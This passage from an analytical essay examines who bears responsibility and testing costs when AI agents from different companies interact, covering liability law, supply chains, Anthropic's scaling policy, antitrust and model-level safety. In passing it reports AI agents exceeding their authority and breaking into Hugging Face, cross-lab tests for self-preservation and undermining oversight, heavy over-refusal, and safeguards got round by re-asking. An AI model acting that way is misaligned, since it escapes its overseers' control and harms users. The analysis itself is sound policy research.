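The third doctrine is *joint liability*, under which an injured person can recover from several wrongdoers who contributed to the same harm. Srinivasan accepts that this could apply in theory but argues that a claimant can't show which agent caused the harm without a record of what passed between them, and that a court can't decide how much of the fault belongs to each company. This is a good argument that damages would be hard to divide among the companies, but a weaker one that the patient would go without compensation. Where liability is joint and several, the patient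 can collect the whole amount from one liable company and leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves. US states differ in how far they allow this.

### Whether existing duties already cover other agents

One could reply to Srinivasan that companies must already consider the foreseeable uses of their products, which for an agent include dealing with other agents. The EU directive nearly makes this explicit. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The recitals give a smart home as an example.

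This reply works well for the latex gloves. Birch knew that its agent would deal with suppliers' agents. An agent that puts a safety requirement in a free-text field and doesn't check that the other side has understood it is arguably less safe than patients have a right to expect. Cedar knew that buyers' agents would send it orders, so its agent probably should not have ignored the notes. A court could find both agents defective because of how they handled the exchange, without identifying a single agent that caused the injury. Cedar couldn't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that a nurse should have read the box, because under EU law a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's mistake contributes to the harm.

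Srinivasan's argument is stronger for longer chains of agents. If Cedar's agent had passed the order to a warehouse agent, which then used a fourth company's agent to find a substitute, the patient might never learn which agents took part. All of their makers might have had a duty to foresee such a problem, but the patient couldn't easily show which had breached that duty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar problem of "many hands" in the EU AI Act's division of duties between providers and deployers.

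Alder would probably escape liability in either version. Birch's design determined where the requirement went, and European law exempts a component's manufacturer if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains the component. So the developer that did the most safety testing may be the least likely to pay for this injury. That gives Alder a legal reason to concentrate on its model. It also means a duty to foresee other agents would fall mainly on companies like Birch and Cedar.

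### Who would pay for a joint test

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a handoff between the agents will cause a $10 million loss. The expected loss is

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000.

A joint test of the agents costs $50,000. Assume for simplicity that it would find the fault and that fixing it would cost nothing. The test is then worthwhile for the three companies as a group, because it costs half as much as the loss it is expected to prevent.

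A $50,000 test that would prevent an expected loss of $100,000 may not be worthwhile for any one of three companies. If a court would make each company pay a third of the damages, each has an expected loss of about $33,333 and won't pay for the test. A company that might have to pay all the damages has an expected loss of $100,000, so it should pay for the test. But if it could reliably recover two-thirds from the others, its expected loss would fall to $33,333 again.

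Recovery is rarely certain. If q is the probability that the company recovers the others' two-thirds, its expected loss is

$100,000 × (1 − 2q/3).

This equals the cost of the test when q is 0.75. A company that expects to pay the whole $10 million should therefore pay for the test unless it has more than a 75% chance of recovering the others' shares.

| Company's position | Expected loss | Its cost for the test | Worth paying? |
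|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pays one-third | $33,333 | $50,000 | No |
| Pays everything and recovers nothing | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Pays everything, with a 50% chance of recovering two-thirds | $66,667 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Pays everything and always recovers two-thirds | $33,333 | $50,000 | No |
| Pays one-third, and all three share the cost of the test | $33,333 | $16,667 | Yes |

In this example, poor records make it harder for the company that pays to recover money from the others, which strengthens its reason to test, but they also make it harder for the injured person to win. If only 40% of such claims succeeded, even a company that had to bear the whole loss would expect to pay $40,000, and the test would no longer be worth $50,000 to it. Liability also gives a company this stronger reason to test only if it knows in advance that it is the likely target. If each of the three has an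 equal chance of paying everything, each again expects to lose $33,333.

Joint and several liability therefore encourages joint testing most when one company knows it will probably pay and can't pass on much of the cost. EU law creates this situation in one special case, by letting a manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small software company whose component it uses. The manufacturer then bears more of the loss and has a better reason to test the combination.

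Negligence law might also help. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, an approach that Judge Learned Hand made famous in 1947. A $50,000 test that prevents an expected $100,000 loss looks like a reasonable precaution, so a court could find all three companies careless for not arranging it. But if each still expected to pay only a third of the loss, none would gain by buying the test alone. They would do best to split the cost, which would leave each about $16,667 better off. To do that, they would have to agree on a test and give one another access to their agents and records, access that companies don't usually have.

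The example shows that ordinary liability can leave a worthwhile joint test unfunded even if every company behaves sensibly and every injured person wins their case. Developers could therefore neglect interactions without believing they are safe. The example doesn't show that developers actually make this calculation.

### Safety documents as evidence

If Alder paid for a joint test and found the problem with the notes field, it would have a document showing that it knew about the danger. That document could help or harm Alder in court, depending on the claim and on what Alder did next.

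Studying an AI model's dangers can increase a company's legal risk when it is accused of aiding someone else's wrongdoing, because it is liable only if it actually knew about the wrongdoing. Carelessly failing to find out isn't enough. In *Garcia*, the judge relied partly on allegations that Google's staff had studied the dangers of an earlier language model and written internal reports about them. If true, these allegations could support the conclusion that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

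Goldman points out that Google might later produce evidence that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the problem. A record that includes the solution is much better for a defendant than a record of the problem alone. Good testing records can also show that a company took reasonable care in a negligence case, but they are less useful in product liability, where the company's care usually isn't the issue. In Europe, a system card that lists every known hazard won't protect the developer either, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

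European law also gives companies less reason to remain ignorant. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The European Union judges this by the most advanced accessible knowledge, not by what the manufacturer knew. If an ordinary joint test would have exposed the problem with the gloves, Birch and Cedar couldn't use this defence just because they had never run one. Not testing could still help them in practice, because a claimant can't obtain the results of a test that nobody carried out.

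There is very little public evidence on whether these considerations stop developers from looking for interaction failures. Legal advice is normally confidential, so outsiders would be unlikely to see it even if it had been decisive. Developers' publications suggest that fear of creating evidence isn't overwhelming. OpenAI published figures on how often its dots agents exceeded their authority, which a claimant's lawyer might well quote. A company mainly trying to avoid written evidence would be very unlikely to publish system cards of this kind. It might still be more cautious about tests involving another company's product, but that is speculation.

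### What the present rules lack

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. For the latex gloves, the log would show that Birch's agent passed on the requirement in the notes field and that Cedar's agent didn't act on it. The EU presumes that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires, so if the law required handoff logs, a company that failed to provide them would begin its defence at a disadvantage. Without such a law, missing logs wouldn't create this presumption.

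Logs are of limited use if nobody can tell whose agent made each entry, so Srinivasan also wants agents to have identities that people can trace to a developer. The US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. Legislators would still have to decide who pays for the harm, and Srinivasan gives them several options. They could make all the developers jointly and severally liable, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

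In the three-company example, no company would buy the test alone if the loss were divided equally. A presumption against the coordinating agent's developer would give one company a reason to buy it, and that company would know before the accident that the presumption applied to it. In the case of the gloves, that company would probably be Birch, which built the agent but has far less experience testing AI than Alder. Birch would need to learn how to test agents or pay someone who already could.

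The liability proposals that politicians and executives discussed in autumn 2026 focused on dangerous models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators wanted companies that make or use advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when those models are misused. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. These proposals would give developers more reason to test what a model can do and to contain it during testing, but they wouldn't give anyone much reason to check whether Cedar's agent reads the notes field.

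## What one company can see, change and share

Liability gives Alder little reason to find out whether Cedar's agent reads the notes field. Alder also couldn't find out just by looking, because the agent runs on another company's model and Cedar keeps its instructions private. This lack of access partly explains why developers test single models, but a developer can examine much more than its own model, and in 2025 two competitors tested each other's models.

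### What a developer controls

Alder's control varies a good deal between the parts of the glove trade, and so do the safety questions it can answer.

| Part of the chain | Alder's control | A question Alder can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Full, unless someone steals them | What can the model do when testers push it to its limit? | What could it do with tools that nobody has built yet? |
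| Training | Full | Does new training make the model exceed its authority less often? | Would that training prevent a failure that starts in Cedar's agent? |
| Alder's own products | Full | Do the filters in Alder's chat app stop dangerous requests? | Has Birch added the filters that a hospital needs? |
| Terms of use | Alder writes them | What has Birch promised not to do? | Is Birch keeping its promise? |
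| Monitoring of its own service | Full, within its privacy promises | What text goes into the model and comes out? | What happened in the warehouse afterwards? |
| Customers' scaffolds | Advice and contract terms only | Does the model behave well in a scaffold like Birch's? | Will it behave well after Birch's next update? |
| Other companies' agents | None | How does the model respond to an imitation of Cedar's agent? | What has Cedar told its agent to do? |
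| Published weights | None once people have copied them | How easily can an attacker remove the safeguards? | Who has copies, and what are they doing with them? |

Alder's most useful form of control is over the model's weights, because it can retrain the model for all its customers at once, for example so that it confirms safety requirements before placing an order. Terms of use are much weaker. Alder can require a person to approve large orders, but it can cut Birch off for breaking that rule only if it notices the violation.

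If Alder's model runs on Alder's own servers, Alder can monitor both sides of the negotiation. The model writes the messages that Birch's agent sends to Cedar's, and Birch's scaffold feeds the replies back into the model. Alder could search this text for orders that keep growing after each reported shortage. That could catch some runaway bargaining without any help from Cedar, but only once the agents were in use. Alder still wouldn't see Cedar's instructions or any step that Birch's scaffold took without the model, and its privacy promises might stop it from keeping or reading the text.

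### Where an organisation's reach ends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government report, offers a more systematic way to think about these limits. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents involved.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Alder's thousand research copies fall into this category, as would a group of agents that Birch used only for its own stock and invoices. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, but each governs only its own agents. In *open environments*, agents interact with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them, so any common rules have to come from voluntary standards.

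The latex glove example shows why the tier matters. If Birch and Cedar traded in a marketplace for hospital supplies, its operator could require every order to state allergy requirements in a fixed field and every seller's agent to confirm them. Neither Alder nor Birch, acting alone, could impose this rule on Cedar. If Birch's agent found Cedar on the open web, there would be no operator to impose the rule, so Birch would have to check each seller's answer itself or avoid such deals.

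An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to operate, regardless of how capable its agents are. The same model can therefore be used in all three tiers at once, and Alder's system card would be the same for each. Reid and colleagues argue that failures between agents often can't be traced to any one agent, so organisations need to govern the whole system of interacting agents.

Reid and colleagues' picture of the market in mid-2026 is more reassuring. They consulted a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents. Companies tightly restricted the agents that dealt with outsiders. When one agent handed a customer to another, it usually passed on the whole original request, so an allergy warning was unlikely to be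 lost. A developer that knew this could reasonably have given interactions between companies a low priority. But a handful of consultations can't establish how common such interactions are, and Reid and colleagues also saw consumers' own agents starting to appear as "users" of companies' services.

The tiers are based on the organisation that deploys the agents, so they don't fit Alder neatly. Even under singular governance, Birch may rent its model from Alder, which can update or withdraw the model.

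### Responsibility along the supply chain

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) is a conceptual analysis of this kind of dependence, with no new data. It argues that companies increasingly build software from services that their suppliers keep running and changing, so several organisations produce each result and usually none controls the whole chain. A company can generally see the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with in turn. The paper calls the limit of this view the *accountability horizon*.

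To assess risk well, someone has to know both how a company made the model and how people use it. Alder knows about the training and Birch knows about the hospital, but neither knows about both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows and controls enough of both to assess the risk reliably, and that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such systems. This goes too far for some dangers, because Alder can discover that its model can help someone make a poison without knowing anything about Birch's wards. The conclusion seems right for the gloves, and they also warn that guarantees about separate components may fail once someone combines them.

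Suppliers also help decide where the horizon lies. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard contracts in which the supplier keeps the right to change or withdraw its service but disclaims responsibility for the results of its use. They wrote in 2023 that suppliers made few checks, if any, on customers' identities or intentions. Anthropic has since begun vetting the customers who get Mythos, so a developer can learn more about its customers when it is worried enough about misuse. Alder could likewise ask Birch which other agents its agent deals with, so if Alder never asks, it is partly choosing not to know.

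Later work mostly agrees, but the evidence is still limited. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks stays inside each supplier, "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality", though this motive is inferred. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have still documented relatively little about how the organisations in AI supply chains are connected.

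Engineers' ideas about their own jobs may further limit what a company sees. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should prevent it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer used the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

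Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. This makes large programs manageable, but it also leads people to think it proper not to know what happens outside their own part. Growth has a similar effect. One participant knew all his current clients but didn't expect to keep track of 10,000. Some teams left ethics paperwork, including a model card, to contractors.

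There were exceptions. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition. Another company cancelled a contract after widespread reports that the customer was using the software unethically, and a participant attributed the decision to the effect of public opinion on profits. In that case at least, the company looked beyond its own product once outsiders linked it to the harm, as the accountability explanation would predict.

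These findings apply only partly to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through contacts and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common the attitudes are. They did the work before ChatGPT and focused mainly on engineers outside the biggest companies that build and run their own products. The leading AI developers sell directly to the public and have staff whose whole job is to look for harm. The findings apply better to Alder's sales to Birch, because Alder's engineers can easily regard the purchasing agent as Birch's business. If modular habits are important, though, they should also appear between teams in one company, where no contract or competition separates them.

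### Anthropic's argument that it can't keep risk low alone

Even a developer that could see everything its own models did would control only the risk from those models. Anthropic made this its main reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026, and the argument remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed for exceptions, and that Anthropic later widened them so it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

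Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research or influence events. Anthropic doesn't think this has happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but won't promise to follow alone.

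A made-up example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If Alder stops and the other four carry on as before, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

Alder adds about 1.8 percentage points, which is its *marginal risk*. But if Alder's pause makes the other four more reckless, raising each one's risk to 2.5%, the total goes back up to about 9.6% and the pause has achieved nothing. If all five had halved their risk to 1%, the total would have been only 4.9%.

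Anthropic's case against pausing alone therefore depends on how competitors would react. According to the policy, a small change in their behaviour could cancel the benefit, but it gives no estimate of how likely that is. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Alder can't avoid those risks by itself, though the five developers together could.

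Under Anthropic's own rules, if the company decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, its next Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to make the public aware of the danger and to encourage regulation.

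The policy also includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that could largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will match their precautions or wait until it can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. A company that can't see its competitors' safeguards may therefore never have to keep such a promise.

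Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they argue that Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to do more. If only strong regulation can solve the problem, and existing rules are too weak, then Anthropic should campaign harder for better ones. In early 2026 they thought it was doing less than this reasoning required, though they acknowledged that the political climate was difficult. They also thought it could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. This seems a fair reply, since a company that says it can't act alone has more reason to use its money and goodwill to get everyone to act.

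Anthropic's argument covers every developer but leaves out interactions between their models. The five-developer calculation combines five separate risks and excludes any harm that requires models from two developers. A company can therefore accept the argument completely and still test its models one at a time.

### Trade secrets, contracts and competition law

If no company can keep the total risk low alone, several could try to do it together, but secrecy and contracts are obstacles. A competitor that tested Alder's unreleased model would learn what it could do and roughly when it would go on sale. Birch may have promised Cedar to keep its prices confidential, which would prevent Birch from giving Alder a transcript of the negotiation. Anthropic lists trade secrets and contractual duties to other organisations among its reasons for removing material from published Risk Reports.

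An intermediary can partly solve this problem. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see almost everything, must keep confidential details to themselves, and may publish their criticisms. Two companies could give the same reviewer access to their agents without showing each other anything.

Competition law is harder to work around. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts tend to condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without examining their effects in much detail, but they usually weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition. A joint safety test should therefore be much easier to defend than an agreement to slow development.

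Uncertainty about antitrust law may still deter companies from working together on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage joint testing and information sharing even when the benefit is demonstrable. An article in Lawfare says a cautious company may hold back just because it thinks enforcers might act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. US companies all stand to lose from foreign competitors distilling their models, yet they weren't working together to stop it. These authors want the law clarified, and they have little direct evidence that uncertainty deters collaboration because, as the International Center for Law & Economics observes, the harm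 lies mainly in collaborations that never happen. Secrecy could also have prevented some of those collaborations.

The fear became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes their case. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers allege that this was an illegal agreement that developed after senior staff at several companies signed a statement in July about the pressure not to slow down alone. They say it would give paying customers less for their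 money, and they want to represent all such customers in the country.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This supports Williams and Freund's reply to Anthropic, since even the plaintiffs accept that Anthropic may campaign for rules that bind everyone.

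The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives could say similar things in public without having made one. If there was an agreement, it may be illegal even if the intentions behind it were good. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. The suit is a poor guide to whether joint tests are legal, though, because if Alder and Cedar's supplier tested their agents together, neither would have to sell less or develop anything more slowly.

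Amodei had foreseen the problem. As Huamani reports, the essay suggested that the US government could mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

The US antitrust agencies had already asked in February for public comments on new guidance for collaboration between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning defined kinds of cooperation that the agencies would not challenge. Safe harbours and AI collaborations also came up when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts, for its series *The Prompt*, what the new guidance should cover. The Chamber's contributors have also considered whether safety cooperation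 between AI competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies, according to its *Antitrust* page.

Agency guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, where the companies mainly need to know how regulators will see it. It would do less for a joint slowdown. Customers brought the September suit, and guidance wouldn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could firmly protect the companies from such suits, and it would have to be sure that a safety agreement wasn't an excuse to avoid competing.

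### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown in the summer of 2025 that competitors could do some testing together without a waiver. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that they could test the models' own behavior.

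Anthropic looked for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Almost all the models from both companies flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of conflicting requests from users, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to some attempts to bypass their safeguards. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which reduced wrong answers but made the models less useful.

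The exercise was valuable because each company's tests could expose faults that the other's had missed, but it covered only publicly released models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a March 2026 analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may keep companies from extending such work to unreleased models. The desire to keep a new model secret would have the same effect.

Neither obstacle explains why the exercise tested models one at a time. The two companies were already cooperating, and the models were on public sale. They could have had a Claude agent and a GPT agent negotiate a sale, one as buyer and the other as seller, and recorded what happened. Either company could probably have done this alone by paying for access to the other's model, if the terms of use allowed it. Few businesses had agents that negotiated with one another in 2025, so the companies may have thought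 other tests were more urgent.

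## How much of the risk is in the model

The risk explanation depends on the claim that most of the danger comes from what a model can do and how it tends to behave. If that is true, Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason to test each other's models one at a time. There is a good case for the claim, but some people, including employees of a leading developer, think it is incomplete.

### Why the weights matter

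The argument for concentrating on the model has five premises:

- Models get most of their dangerous knowledge and skill from training.
- A model's habits, such as lying about its work, go with its weights into every product.
- Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
- Every copy of a model has the same flaws.
- Only a few companies train the most capable models.

Therefore, the best way to reduce risk is to check and fix models before they leave the companies that train them.

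Experiments with training data support the claim about knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text with dangerous uses from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't learn the biological knowledge used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, even after long further training. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, reasons that a model that never learned how to make a bomb won't be much help with one, even if someone gets past all its refusals.

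*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from training data, instead of whole documents, can be a cheap and scalable way to shape what a model is able to do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's experiments, on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced ability in the filtered subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. This is encouraging, but these models were small by current standards, and the trend would have to continue a long way to cover the leading models.

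Some developers of AI for biology already filter their training data. Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. A newer technique gathers the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can cut that part out. The developer then has two models, one with the knowledge, for trusted users, and one without it. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable don't differ in this way, because they share one set of weights.

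Filtering doesn't stop a user from giving a model documents that weren't in its training data. A model might also work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts, a problem that *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists as unsolved.

The evidence on habits is more mixed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested for bias, untruthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

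The averages also hid large differences between models. On the flattery questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Much of this may reflect a change in the test, because the scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice answers when it passed the question on. Gringras found that removing them could change scores by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. So a model's habits seem to carry over into many products, as OpenAI also found when it compared Astra in dots and in Codex. But a developer can't safely assume they will carry over into an untested scaffold, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

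The claim about published weights is the strongest of the five. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models in mid-2026. The better one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible".

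The weights matter in closed models too, because the safeguards on those models aren't fully reliable. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which makes the model a convenient place to intervene but doesn't show that most of the risk is there. Inspectors might check a reservoir instead of a million kitchen taps even if most of the contamination came from the pipes. The small number of developers therefore fits the accountability explanation just as well.

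### What a model can't know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the conclusion that safety work should concentrate on the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write mainly about the limits of AI, and their essay is mostly about misuse. Their argument is roughly this:

- Whether a piece of help is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it.
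- The model usually can't see what the person will do.
- A model that refused everything open to misuse would also refuse a great many harmless requests.

Therefore, most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the details are on a web page. An honest manager might send the same message. The malicious part is the page, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A model could avoid helping only by refusing to write ordinary emails, so they recommend email scanners and lists of blocked addresses instead.

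They make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) supports the premise that a model lacks the context to judge some requests. Safety systems refuse an openly harmful question about a virus but answer related, ambiguous questions that attackers can exploit. Whether to answer those questions depends on who is asking and why. A developer can find that out by checking customers' identities, but it can't train that information into the model's weights.

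Later evidence weakens parts of the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the difficult parts were practical, such as growing cells without killing them. But by December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were outperforming PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, which help with those practical parts. The essay also judged that the open models of early 2024 added little cybersecurity risk, and AISI's results make that judgement hard to defend for current models.

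The premise that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse has held up better, though it is weaker for agents. A model that writes one email for a phishing scheme has almost no information about the rest of the scheme, but an agent that also builds the web page and collects the passwords has nearly all of it. A careful criminal can still limit what each model is given by dividing the work between several accounts or several companies' models.

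Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for some safety work on models. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is wrong in any context, so a model should always refuse to make it. They also think developers should keep testing how models could help attackers, to give people building defences an early warning. But they want outsiders to lead those tests. A developer that built the best possible hacking tool out of its own model might have to admit that it was selling something dangerous, so it has an incentive not to find out. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra is a counterexample, though the incentive remains.

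The essay also contains an early version of the accountability explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people still believe safety is a property of models because it "would be convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies could tell whether a model was safe to release, and courts would know whom to hold liable. They give no evidence that convenience is the cause, but their account fits how legislators chose a compute threshold.

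Cullen O'Keefe, the director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied two months later. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with many of the essay's points but objects to its sweeping conclusion. His reply amounts to this:

- Changing a model sometimes makes its use safer.
- A change can be worth making even though safety also depends on context.

Some safety measures belong in the model, and others belong in the system or the place where people use it. Someone has to work out which is best in each case.

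Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that changing a model sometimes helps. The dispute is over their claim about what is lost when a model refuses harmless requests, and in particular how often that loss is too great. A footnote to their essay shows how close the two sides are, with an example O'Keefe could also have used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. They then wrote that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, but refusing to write any emails isn't.

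The disagreement is therefore about whether a restriction's benefits justify the burden on legitimate users. Blocking all advanced virology would inconvenience a fairly small number of scientists, and a developer could give most of them access after checking who they were. The better models get at virology, the more useful refusals become. A heading in the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) states the general rule that interventions further upstream, meaning closer to the making of chips and models, are more blunt.

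### Ability that people add after training

Neither side of that exchange questioned whether a model's abilities come mainly from training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) do, in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Nine of the eleven work at Google DeepMind and two at GovAI. Their argument also has three premises:

- Assessing a model before release works only if the developer can find out what people will be able to do with it.
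- People increasingly add to a model's abilities after training.
- No developer can anticipate everything they will add.

Therefore, assessing and fixing models before release will become less effective, and other measures have to supplement it.

One of the three kinds of addition that Goemans and colleagues describe is an *inference gain*, which comes from letting a model use more computation while it works on a problem. For example, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own draft answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If extra computation can make up for a weaker model, an attacker may not need to get past the safeguards on a leading one.

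In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much six models' scores improved when the models could use far more tokens than testers usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the set had only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On a broad test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On one software engineering test, nearly doubling a limit that was already large added only 0.3 points.

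The hacking results are the most worrying for anyone judging whether a model is safe. All ten models AISI tested on 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. If a developer stopped testing there, its results would reflect the token limit as much as the model's ability.

A *systems gain* comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Outside groups have since built similar systems. In autumn 2025, a group working for the Chinese state built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for espionage. Designing a good scaffold takes skill, but anyone can copy one once its design is public. Goemans and colleagues add that most products built on leading models, such as language-learning apps,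 don't extend what those models can do, so developers don't need to worry about every product.

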